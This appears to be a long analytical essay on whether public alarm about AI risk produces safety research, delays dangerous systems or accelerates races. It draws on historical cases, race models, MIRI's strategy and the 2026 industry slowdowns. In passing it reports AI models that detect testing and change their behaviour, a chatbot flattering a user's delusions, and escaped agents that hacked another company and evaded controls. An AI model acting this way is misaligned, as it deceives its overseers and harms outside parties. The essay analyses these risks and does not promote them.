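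The result is less certain than it looks from these numbers. When Aghion and colleagues analysed each firm's patents country by country, green attitudes had no clear effect at the average level of competition, but still had an effect where competition was stronger. People who say in a survey that they would pay higher taxes may also influence companies as voters, as well as customers. The study controls for fuel prices and existing environmental policy, but companies may have been preparing for laws they expected later.

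Attitudes also can't explain why cars became cleaner in those years. In most of the countries, concern for the environment fell between 2000 and 2010, while the share of clean patents rose by 35 percentage points. Fuel prices doubled, and drivers pay them whether or not they care about the climate. Aghion and colleagues attribute about 20 of the 35 points to fuel prices. They estimate that realistic increases in both green attitudes and competition would still help, raising clean innovation as much as a 17% rise in fuel prices would.

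### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Public pressure made American nuclear plants somewhat safer after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. The accident released little radiation but frightened the country. Regulators demanded better training and control rooms, the industry set up its own inspection body, and emergency shutdowns at existing plants became much rarer.

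It did much less for new reactors. American utilities ordered none for nearly thirty years, though only partly because of the accident. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already led to many cancellations. On Long Island, the owners of the Shoreham plant spent roughly $6 billion on a reactor that never went into commercial operation. Regulators now wanted a workable evacuation plan, and the county refused to take part in one. In 1986, engineers in Idaho switched off the cooling pumps of an experimental reactor and showed that it would shut itself down safely without anyone intervening. Although this addressed one of the public's main worries, Congress ended the programme in 1994, partly over cost and fears about the spread of nuclear weapons.

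Opposition to genetically modified crops left even less opportunity for a fix. In the late 1990s European supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own products, and from 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops. Much of the money companies spent in response went on labelling and on keeping modified and ordinary crops apart. Monsanto, the leading developer, had a potato that resisted beetles and so needed less insecticide. It withdrew the potato in 2001, after McDonald's and other large buyers rejected it.

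Some people objected that genes from genetically modified crops might spread to other plants. Seed companies had a possible remedy in plants that produced sterile seeds. Campaigners hated this even more, because farmers would be unable to save seed for the next year, and in 1999 Monsanto promised not to sell such plants.

### What separates the cases

| Case | A substitute that satisfies the critics | A harm that people can measure | Few producers | A rule that names the result |
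|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes, after research | Yes | Yes | Yes, a 50% cut |
| Cars | Partly | Yes | No | Partly, through emission limits |
| Nuclear power | For some critics | Radiation yes, the chance of a rare accident hardly | Yes | Mostly rules on equipment and procedure |
| Modified crops | No | No clear harm from eating approved crops | Yes | No |

Four cases are too few to prove anything, and it is easy to find a pattern in them in hindsight. Having few producers doesn't seem to distinguish the successes from the failures, since a handful of companies also dominated reactors and modified seeds. The number of producers probably matters more for reaching an agreement than for getting research done. The EPA named only five American producers of bulk CFCs in 1978, so few companies had to be persuaded.

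The first column looks more important. People objected to what one refrigerant gas did in the atmosphere, not to refrigeration itself, so switching to a different gas ended the argument. Many opponents of genetically modified crops objected to the modification itself, so no engineering could satisfy them. A company facing such critics does better to drop the product or fight the critics than to improve the product.

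### How AI compares

The public has both kinds of objection to AI. A safer product could satisfy the 86% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI companies should meet independent safety standards, but it might not satisfy the 58% who told Bryson Gillette that companies shouldn't build superintelligent AI.

AI risk is harder to measure than ozone depletion, which scientists could measure from the ground without affecting it. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that some AI models now recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo Research found so much of this in one Claude model that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

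This also makes it hard to write a rule that requires a specific result. A law could require a model to resist 99% of a fixed set of jailbreaks, but nobody knows how to write one that requires a model to be half as misaligned. Existing rules and company commitments mostly require developers to identify and assess risks, not to achieve a particular result. The laws and pauses of 2026 may change what developers do, but they don't provide a way to measure misalignment.

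Few companies can build the most capable models, which should make agreement easier. But models whose weights anyone can download are only an estimated 3 to 12 months behind, and users can remove their safeguards. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, but a model file is much harder to stop at a border than a tank of CFCs. Chemists looking for CFC replacements also had a short list of molecules to try, while alignment researchers have many ideas but no comparable list.

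Public pressure could still achieve a lot quickly on some AI problems. More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. It concludes that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. For sexual abuse images of children, it describes the science as comparatively mature and says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. Some commercial providers still lack effective safeguards against using AI to "undress" people in photographs.

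This judgement comes from experts, many of whom would benefit from more spending on safety, but it is plausible. It suggests that public pressure is most likely to work where a fix already exists. Adopting existing fixes would prevent real harm without bringing a technical solution to AI risk any closer. The Consensus also says that the science doesn't adequately cover some severe risks, so companies can't simply adopt an existing fix for those.

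### Visible faults and deeper ones

The spray cans are a worrying precedent. Customers got CFCs removed from a product they could see and hold, then lost interest, and the companies stopped looking for the harder substitutes. An AI company under pressure might likewise stop its chatbot from insulting people or explaining how to make a bomb, and do nothing more. A filter can block these answers without changing why the model produces them. Customers also can't tell whether a model behaves well only because it is being watched.

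The usual reply is that visible faults can be early forms of deeper ones. A chatbot that tells a vulnerable person his delusions are true may do so because its training rewarded pleasing people, and a far more capable system with the same flaw might please its testers by hiding problems from them. Behaviour that undermines human control already interferes with safety testing, and Bengio and colleagues treat it as an early warning that people could lose control of AI. Public anger about today's failures could then lead companies and governments to fund research that matters later.

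Whether public pressure gets a fix paid for depends on the kind of fix. Pumps replaced CFCs in deodorants but couldn't replace them in refrigerators. The chemical substitutes had more uses. The most frequently cited patent in Dugoua's collection combines one of them with a common asthma drug for use in inhalers, which the 1978 ban on sprays had exempted. A filter on a chatbot's answers is more like the pump, while a training method that makes models honest even when nobody checks would be more like the chemical substitutes. Customers can't easily tell the two kinds of fix apart, so they will probably reward whichever is cheaper. A regulator could distinguish them better by testing models in situations their developers had not prepared for, if the models couldn't detect that they were being tested.

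Even a versatile fix may not make people safer. Guest and colleagues warned that alignment research can backfire, and Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, goes further, arguing that whether any technical advance is safe depends on who uses it. This is especially relevant when customers exert pressure through what they buy. According to the Singapore Consensus, doubts about reliability and security are among the main barriers to adopting AI agents, so a company that fixes those faults will sell more agents, including to customers who use them badly.

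The effort to protect the ozone layer is a milder example. Some of the gases that replaced CFCs turned out to warm the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. They met the standard set by the Montreal Protocol, which concerned only ozone. In 2016 governments had to amend the Protocol again to phase down these gases.

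## Whether public concern buys time for research

Public concern could help even before there is a fix for companies to adopt, if it delays dangerous systems until someone finds one. Some campaigners think this is the main reason to tell the public about AI risk. They think a warning can help by slowing AI development, even if it doesn't recruit any researchers.

In the toy model of effort and time, extending the time available from three years to four raises the chance of success from 49.2% to 53.4%, assuming yearly effort stays the same. If the slowdown also reduced yearly effort by a quarter in all four years, the gain would disappear.

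### A research institute turns to the public

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent about twenty years on alignment before prioritising policy and public communication. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recounts this history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders thought their latest research programme, begun in 2017, had largely failed.

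In 2023 MIRI began working for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon gives two reasons. The staff had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of them had expected. The public and officials had also been more receptive than the staff expected. Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most visited web page for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened an AI forum by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan looked worse to him.

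MIRI wants far more than an extra year. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it hoped governments would stop frontier development for "a very long time". Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares don't think people should attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would first find ways to make humans smarter, then leave the problem to those smarter humans. If they are right, a short delay for ordinary alignment research would achieve very little.

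One MIRI staff member disagreed with the new priorities, thinking that MIRI was better at research and that over the next one to three years, technical arguments aimed at company decision-makers and government advisers would achieve more than philosophical appeals to the public. So far the dissenter seems closer to the truth, since companies slowed down before Congress passed anything. A reader commenting on the announcement predicted that MIRI would fail politically and succeed only in putting people off technical work. Even if MIRI did put people off, the share of conference papers on safety still grew more than fivefold between 2023 and 2026.

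MIRI said it was interested in the public because elected officials want to please their constituents. It also planned a short book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares, which came out in September 2025 and reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025). In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the institute said it was too early to judge the book's impact but noted that mainstream coverage of the industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. The book had no obvious effect on the polls, but it may have influenced officials or company employees, whom polls hardly reach.

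### Two appeals that stopped nobody

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Polling cited by Roussel and colleagues found that about 60% of Americans supported the request. No developer observed the pause. Any company that paused would have risked falling behind, with no assurance that its competitors would pause too, which is the kind of race the letter warned about.

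Governments responded to the alarm about AI in 2023. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the federal government, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park about catastrophic risks, and in May 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. These measures produced information about AI systems, but none required anyone to delay AI development. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

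The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Bengio signed this too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. In the institute's own polling, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Development continued, but the idea reached Congress eleven months later. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until federal regulations were in place.

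### The slowdowns of 2026

In 2026 some companies did slow down.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Most likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause parts of their training for a few weeks | Their models had broken into other organisations' systems |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for the industry to slow down | Faster AI progress, by his own account |
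| Late September | OpenAI pauses more training and shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent evading controls, and poor results in internal safety tests |
| 29 September | Six chief executives sign a White House accord on safety audits | Political attention after the incidents, and a preference for voluntary rules |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks to its next model | Concern about security and alignment, perhaps helped by commercial interest |

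OpenAI's first pause has the clearest cause. In July its escaped agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times reported that neither company knew at first. OpenAI had an obvious reason to stop training that might lead to another attack. Public concern doesn't explain the timing, because Americans were about equally worried in 2023, when no company paused. Public concern may have affected how long the pauses lasted, since many people were watching by then.

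Insiders added to the pressure. Employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, one Anthropic researcher resigned in public, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Companies find it harder to ignore worried engineers than worried voters, because a competitor would like to hire the engineers.

In a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an incentive to exaggerate his company's good influence. But if he is even partly right, concern among a few thousand engineers could slow AI more than concern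 among millions of voters.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic governments to work with the industry to regulate the pace, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

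The White House accord did much less. It is voluntary, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes its main measures as internal and external safety audits. Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself, signed it alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Illinois has also adopted a law on AI audits. An audit can find a reason to delay a model, but it gives researchers more time only if someone acts on that finding.

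### A delay that investors liked

When Amodei published his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on future ones, with an exception for safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date. In October, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market listing documents. It released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning the essay was published, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway. So the delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much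 with investors. The delay was probably real, because a false statement in a listing document carries legal risk, and a company can want both a safer model and a better reputation.

Anthropic's lobbying gives more reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said the only federal bill Anthropic had backed would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he liked most of Amodei's proposals but predicted the company would oppose them in practice.

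### What voters have moved so far

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it. Public First, a political fund that wants stricter AI rules and has money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. A rival fund that wants light regulation backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, but many were in safe seats, so the success rates aren't comparable. Both win counts come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

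The midterm election is hard to read as a vote for slower frontier development. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the free-market Cato Institute, observes that AI came closest to being on the ballot in local measures on data centres, most of which passed. People may vote against a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity prices. Developers can also build elsewhere, and Google has since announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

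Public concern is most likely to give researchers more time through a law that binds every company, but no such federal law exists yet. A month after the election, Congress had several bills but no agreement on which ideas to adopt. A new group called Irreplaceable had just launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, because the public was more engaged and states were passing laws.

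### How much time this adds up to

In the toy model, adding six weeks to three years raises the chance of success by about half a percentage point, and only if every developer waits. Google did not wait, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the most dangerous system comes from a company that carried on, Anthropic's delay gives the world no extra time.

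A law could add more time. Amodei proposes that every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. If the rule applied to four generations of models, and each wait delayed the next generation by its full length, it would add 8 to 12 months. That would raise the chance of a technical solution by about 3 to 4 percentage points.

The actual gain would probably be smaller, because a developer could keep working with its older models during the wait. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told reporters that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to another part of Amodei's plan, which would have regulators approve models case by case. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies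 could continue as before with official approval.

### When a moratorium would suit a country

The standard objection to slowing down is that rivals will catch up. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies slowed down, a one-year delay could erase that lead. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

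Roussel and colleagues used game theory to ask whether a country would ever stop out of self-interest. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* is the advantage of winning. If the winner loses control of its system, both states lose *C*. The chance of this is 15% if the winner raced, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if it paused.

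Racing makes a state more likely to win. How much more depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence: the larger σ is, the less a head start matters. Let *s* be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85 here), and *q* the rival's chance of winning when both states behave in the same way. A state will then join a rival's pause if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)q-1,$$

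and will pause even while its rival races if

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{(1-s)/\sigma}-1\right)q-1.$$

These formulas give the following thresholds for *C*:

| Situation | Joins a rival's pause | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first, with a smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
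| A state with only a 20% chance of winning (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 3.1 | 14.8 |

In the first row, both states race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each prefers to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust, which a treaty with inspections could provide. In the last row, a state that is far behind is harder to persuade to pause, since racing is its best chance of overtaking the leader.

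Warnings could matter by changing what governments believe about *C*. But the race continues even though extinction is surely more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. In the model, this can happen if governments don't trust one another. Another explanation is that leaders think the risk is lower than 15%. A leader who puts it at 1%, and expects racing to give the same advantage, would join a pause only if *C* were at least 38. Trump, who has called the warnings a hoax, may put the risk even lower. If leaders do doubt the risk, a campaign would do more good by persuading them that catastrophe is likely than by describing how terrible it would be.

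The model leaves out a lot. Each state makes a single choice, acts as one rational player and sees the true value of *C*, and the race ends when somebody wins. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain. More importantly for the argument about time, they assume that a state which pauses will build a perfectly safe system if it wins, so the model can't show that a pause would produce a technical solution.

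The paper's claim that governments increasingly fear losing control is also weaker than its mathematics. The evidence for it consists of expert statements, new institutions and a few polls. These are mostly from 2023, so they can't show a trend. The paper had not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised both the letter and the statement.

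There is some evidence that China might join a pause. In October 2026 MIRI published a collection of statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures, which it reads as showing that China has been consistently willing to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Such statements are easy to make. They suggest that negotiations are worth trying, but a government would want some way to verify a pause before it stopped its own companies.

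Competition between companies in one country is easier to manage, because a single law can bind all of them. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a similar point on the day of Amodei's second essay. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reported that they called for shared safety standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind.

### Whether researchers would use the time

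Extra time helps only if researchers can make progress during it, and some of their work needs the newest systems. Studies of deception, for example, were rare until language models became capable of it. If developers had stopped building more capable models in 2019, researchers would have had several more years to study models that were too weak to deceive.

That is a good argument against pausing too early, but it is weaker now because a pause in training would leave researchers with the existing models, which have plenty of failures nobody has fixed. Capable models can also do some of the research themselves. One commenter on MIRI's announcement asked when it would be best to pause, since waiting brings more powerful research tools but also the risk of stopping too late. Nobody knows, which is a reason to prepare the means of stopping in advance. MIRI asks governments and companies to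 build such an "off switch" even if they don't intend to use it yet.

Extra research time can also be wasted. MIRI thinks that most alignment researchers aren't working on the hardest part of the problem. If that is true, more years of the same work wouldn't help much. A slowdown could also reduce the wealth of donors who fund safety research. On the other hand, a company that postpones a model can move its engineers to safety work. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and will move more than 100 others, including some who led work on capabilities.

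If a slowdown moves people in this way, it increases both research effort and the time available. In the toy model, with one extra year and 20% more effort throughout, researchers would complete 48 units of work instead of 30, and the chance of success would rise by almost 7 percentage points. If they instead managed only half their usual work in the extra year, because they lacked money or new systems to study, the gain would be about 2 points.

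## Whether warnings speed up the building of dangerous AI

A campaign that gives researchers an extra year achieves nothing if it also prompts somebody to build dangerous AI a year sooner. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information. The danger can come from details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or from the idea alone, if a skilled reader can work out the rest. An attention hazard can exist even when the idea and the details are already public, because someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a warning about the most potent one shows them which to pick.

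Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion of an idea often backfire, since an enemy who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable.

### The anthrax memo

The standard example is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, sent to the group's military chief on 15 April 1999. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by often voicing the fear that such weapons were simple to make from ordinary supplies. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, who quote the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*, suggest that he may have had William Cohen, then the American defence secretary, in mind. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population.

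The memo may not fully explain al-Qaeda's interest. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, thought it began after a Japanese cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda had also had a committee on weapons of mass destruction since the early 1990s, so its leaders were already looking for such weapons, and Cohen may have helped them choose which kind to pursue.

Al-Qaeda's anthrax project started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first microbiologist never obtained a deadly strain, and al-Qaeda abandoned its laboratory after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001. Al-Zawahiri had got the idea from warnings but lacked money and skilled staff, while some of the people who heard the early warnings about AI had plenty of both.

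### Caution and competition

Anyone who warns about AI has to persuade listeners that it could become enormously powerful and that rushing to build it could be disastrous for everyone, including the builder. The first claim is easier to grasp, and a listener who accepts only that claim has a reason to build it quickly.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, described the two resulting attitudes in *How to make the best of the most important century?*. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from haste, so countries and companies should cooperate and take their time. In the "competition" frame, the outcome depends on who builds powerful AI first, so the right people should go faster.

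Karnofsky expects people to prefer competition, for reasons that have little to do with whether it is the right approach. He thinks they get more excited about helping the good side win than about avoiding an unintended disaster, and that they are too confident about which side is good. Speeding up a company or a country is also lucrative. He adds that most people find it easier to fear a rival than a misaligned machine, which sounds like science fiction.

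He takes both frames seriously and is unsure which matters more. They can also lead to the same action, because someone who fears haste may still hurry to gain a lead and then use it to slow down. Several founders of AI companies have reasoned roughly this way.

### How some of the people who were warned became builders

By 2010 Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for years. The investor Peter Thiel was an early funder of his institute. DeepMind, a new London company that wanted to build general-purpose AI, was looking for money. Yudkowsky had inspired one of its founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, according to the journalist Keach Hagey in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. Alton's *The end is nigh* also says he helped introduce the founders to their first funder. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

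On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded that it almost certainly couldn't. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some kind of nonprofit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email. According to a commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, both men had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI with several others that December.

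Musk's fear of AI was largely a fear of one competitor, Google's DeepMind. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and colleagues recalled him worrying that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks.) OpenAI began as a safer alternative to Google, but it came to need spending that matched Google's. In December 2018 Musk told Altman that OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside Google without "billions per year immediately", according to an exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Musk v. Altman begins*.

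Musk later sued OpenAI for betraying its nonprofit mission, and a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). At the trial, he said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google. The judge remarked to the lawyers that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described (AP, *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026). Musk launched that company, xAI, in 2023, the year he signed the call for a six-month pause. He said fear had kept him from launching an AI company until then (Jacobs, *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails*), which is hard to reconcile with his earlier donations to OpenAI.

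In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding, and been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing a critic, so the ranking deserves little weight, but he was in a position to know why he had started OpenAI.

Dario Amodei, who had led an AI safety team at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they started Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that put safety first. They argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and that a careful company at the frontier could influence the others. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's writing had helped persuade of the risks from AI, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

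These founders and funders read long books and essays, went to the same conferences and knew one another. None of them seems to have come to the subject through a mass campaign. So the history is mainly evidence against persuading rich technologists, though the same kind of outreach also produced the 2015 safety grants. Musk gave nearly four times as much to OpenAI as to those grants, but OpenAI also spent some of its money on safety research.

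### Why a careful team might still cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

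Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, at

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

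or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The table applies the paper's formulas to μ = 2, which means that the range of capabilities is twice as large as the advantage a team gets from dropping every precaution.

| Teams and hostility | Risk of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
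| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less hostility between teams always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

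Warnings could change both the number of teams and the hostility between them, *e*. Adding a third team raises the risk in the top right-hand cell from 42% to 53%, and hostility would have to fall from 1 to about 0.7 to offset that increase. A warning lowers *e* if it persuades teams to fear disaster much more than a rival's victory. Musk's view of DeepMind had the opposite effect, because it made a rival's victory look terrible and helped to add a team.

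The result about information is the least reliable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager dropped the assumption that the most capable team is certain to win, since luck plays a part in developing any new technology. If luck matters a lot, no team cuts corners, because the gain isn't worth the risk. It is most dangerous for every team to know the others' capabilities only when small advantages are nearly decisive. They also assumed that losing teams can contribute to the danger, which made all teams less careful on balance, because each then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness.

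*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that become more profitable as their technology improves, but face a growing risk of a disaster that would end both businesses. If another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 5% and carry a 3% risk of disaster, the firm continues. At a 6% risk, it would rather stop, provided that its rival also stops. A warning can therefore encourage a firm to stop if it raises the firm's estimate of the risk, or to continue if it raises the firm's estimate of the profits.

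If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the risk exceeds the gain. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. They are certain to do so if each is sufficiently convinced that its rival would never stop. A warning that portrays a competitor as reckless could make that belief more common.

Laboratory evidence on such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and better paid. Unsafe choices built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and participants' own taste for risk all helped to drive unsafe choices. But the risk fell only on the person who took it,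 whereas a catastrophe from AI would also harm other people.

### Whether the companies would have arisen anyway

Somebody would very probably have built powerful language models even without Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Google already owned DeepMind when Altman wrote to Musk, and in 2017 Google researchers trying to improve machine translation published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also cites a 2020 Global Catastrophic Risk Institute survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them. Some of the 72 may have been imitating DeepMind and OpenAI, and few had the money to compete.

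The warnings are more likely to have changed when the race started. Google had capable language models in 2022 but had not released a chatbot like ChatGPT to the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google rushed out its own chatbot and merged its two main AI laboratories. This fits Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The race could have started a year or two sooner because of OpenAI, but that is a guess.

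Suppose the early warnings brought dangerous AI forward by one year, leaving three years instead of four. In the toy model of effort and time, the companies that resulted from the warnings would have to raise effective research effort by a third to make up for the lost year. They might have done so. Anthropic does a lot of alignment research, and researchers would have had fewer models to study if they had to rely on Google. Anthropic also says it trained a first version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it, although it entered the market the following year.

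Founders who worry about AI do not necessarily run careful companies. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup* reports that Musk once called an OpenAI intern a "jackass" for challenging him about AI safety at a company meeting. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Her testimony is one person's account of a private conversation.

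It is also unclear what the new companies were protecting the world from. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Musk had feared a victory by Hassabis, who turned out to be fairly open to stopping and might have found it easier with fewer rivals. Without the early warnings, however, DeepMind might have had a different investor, and perhaps different leaders who would have refused to stop.

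### Whether there is still a secret to give away

Musk testified that in 2015 Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" for AI. Few investors took AGI seriously then, so a book that persuaded two or three of them could make a real difference. By the time of the trial, OpenAI's latest funding round had valued it at about $852 billion, and investors no longer needed a philosopher's book to learn that AI might be powerful.

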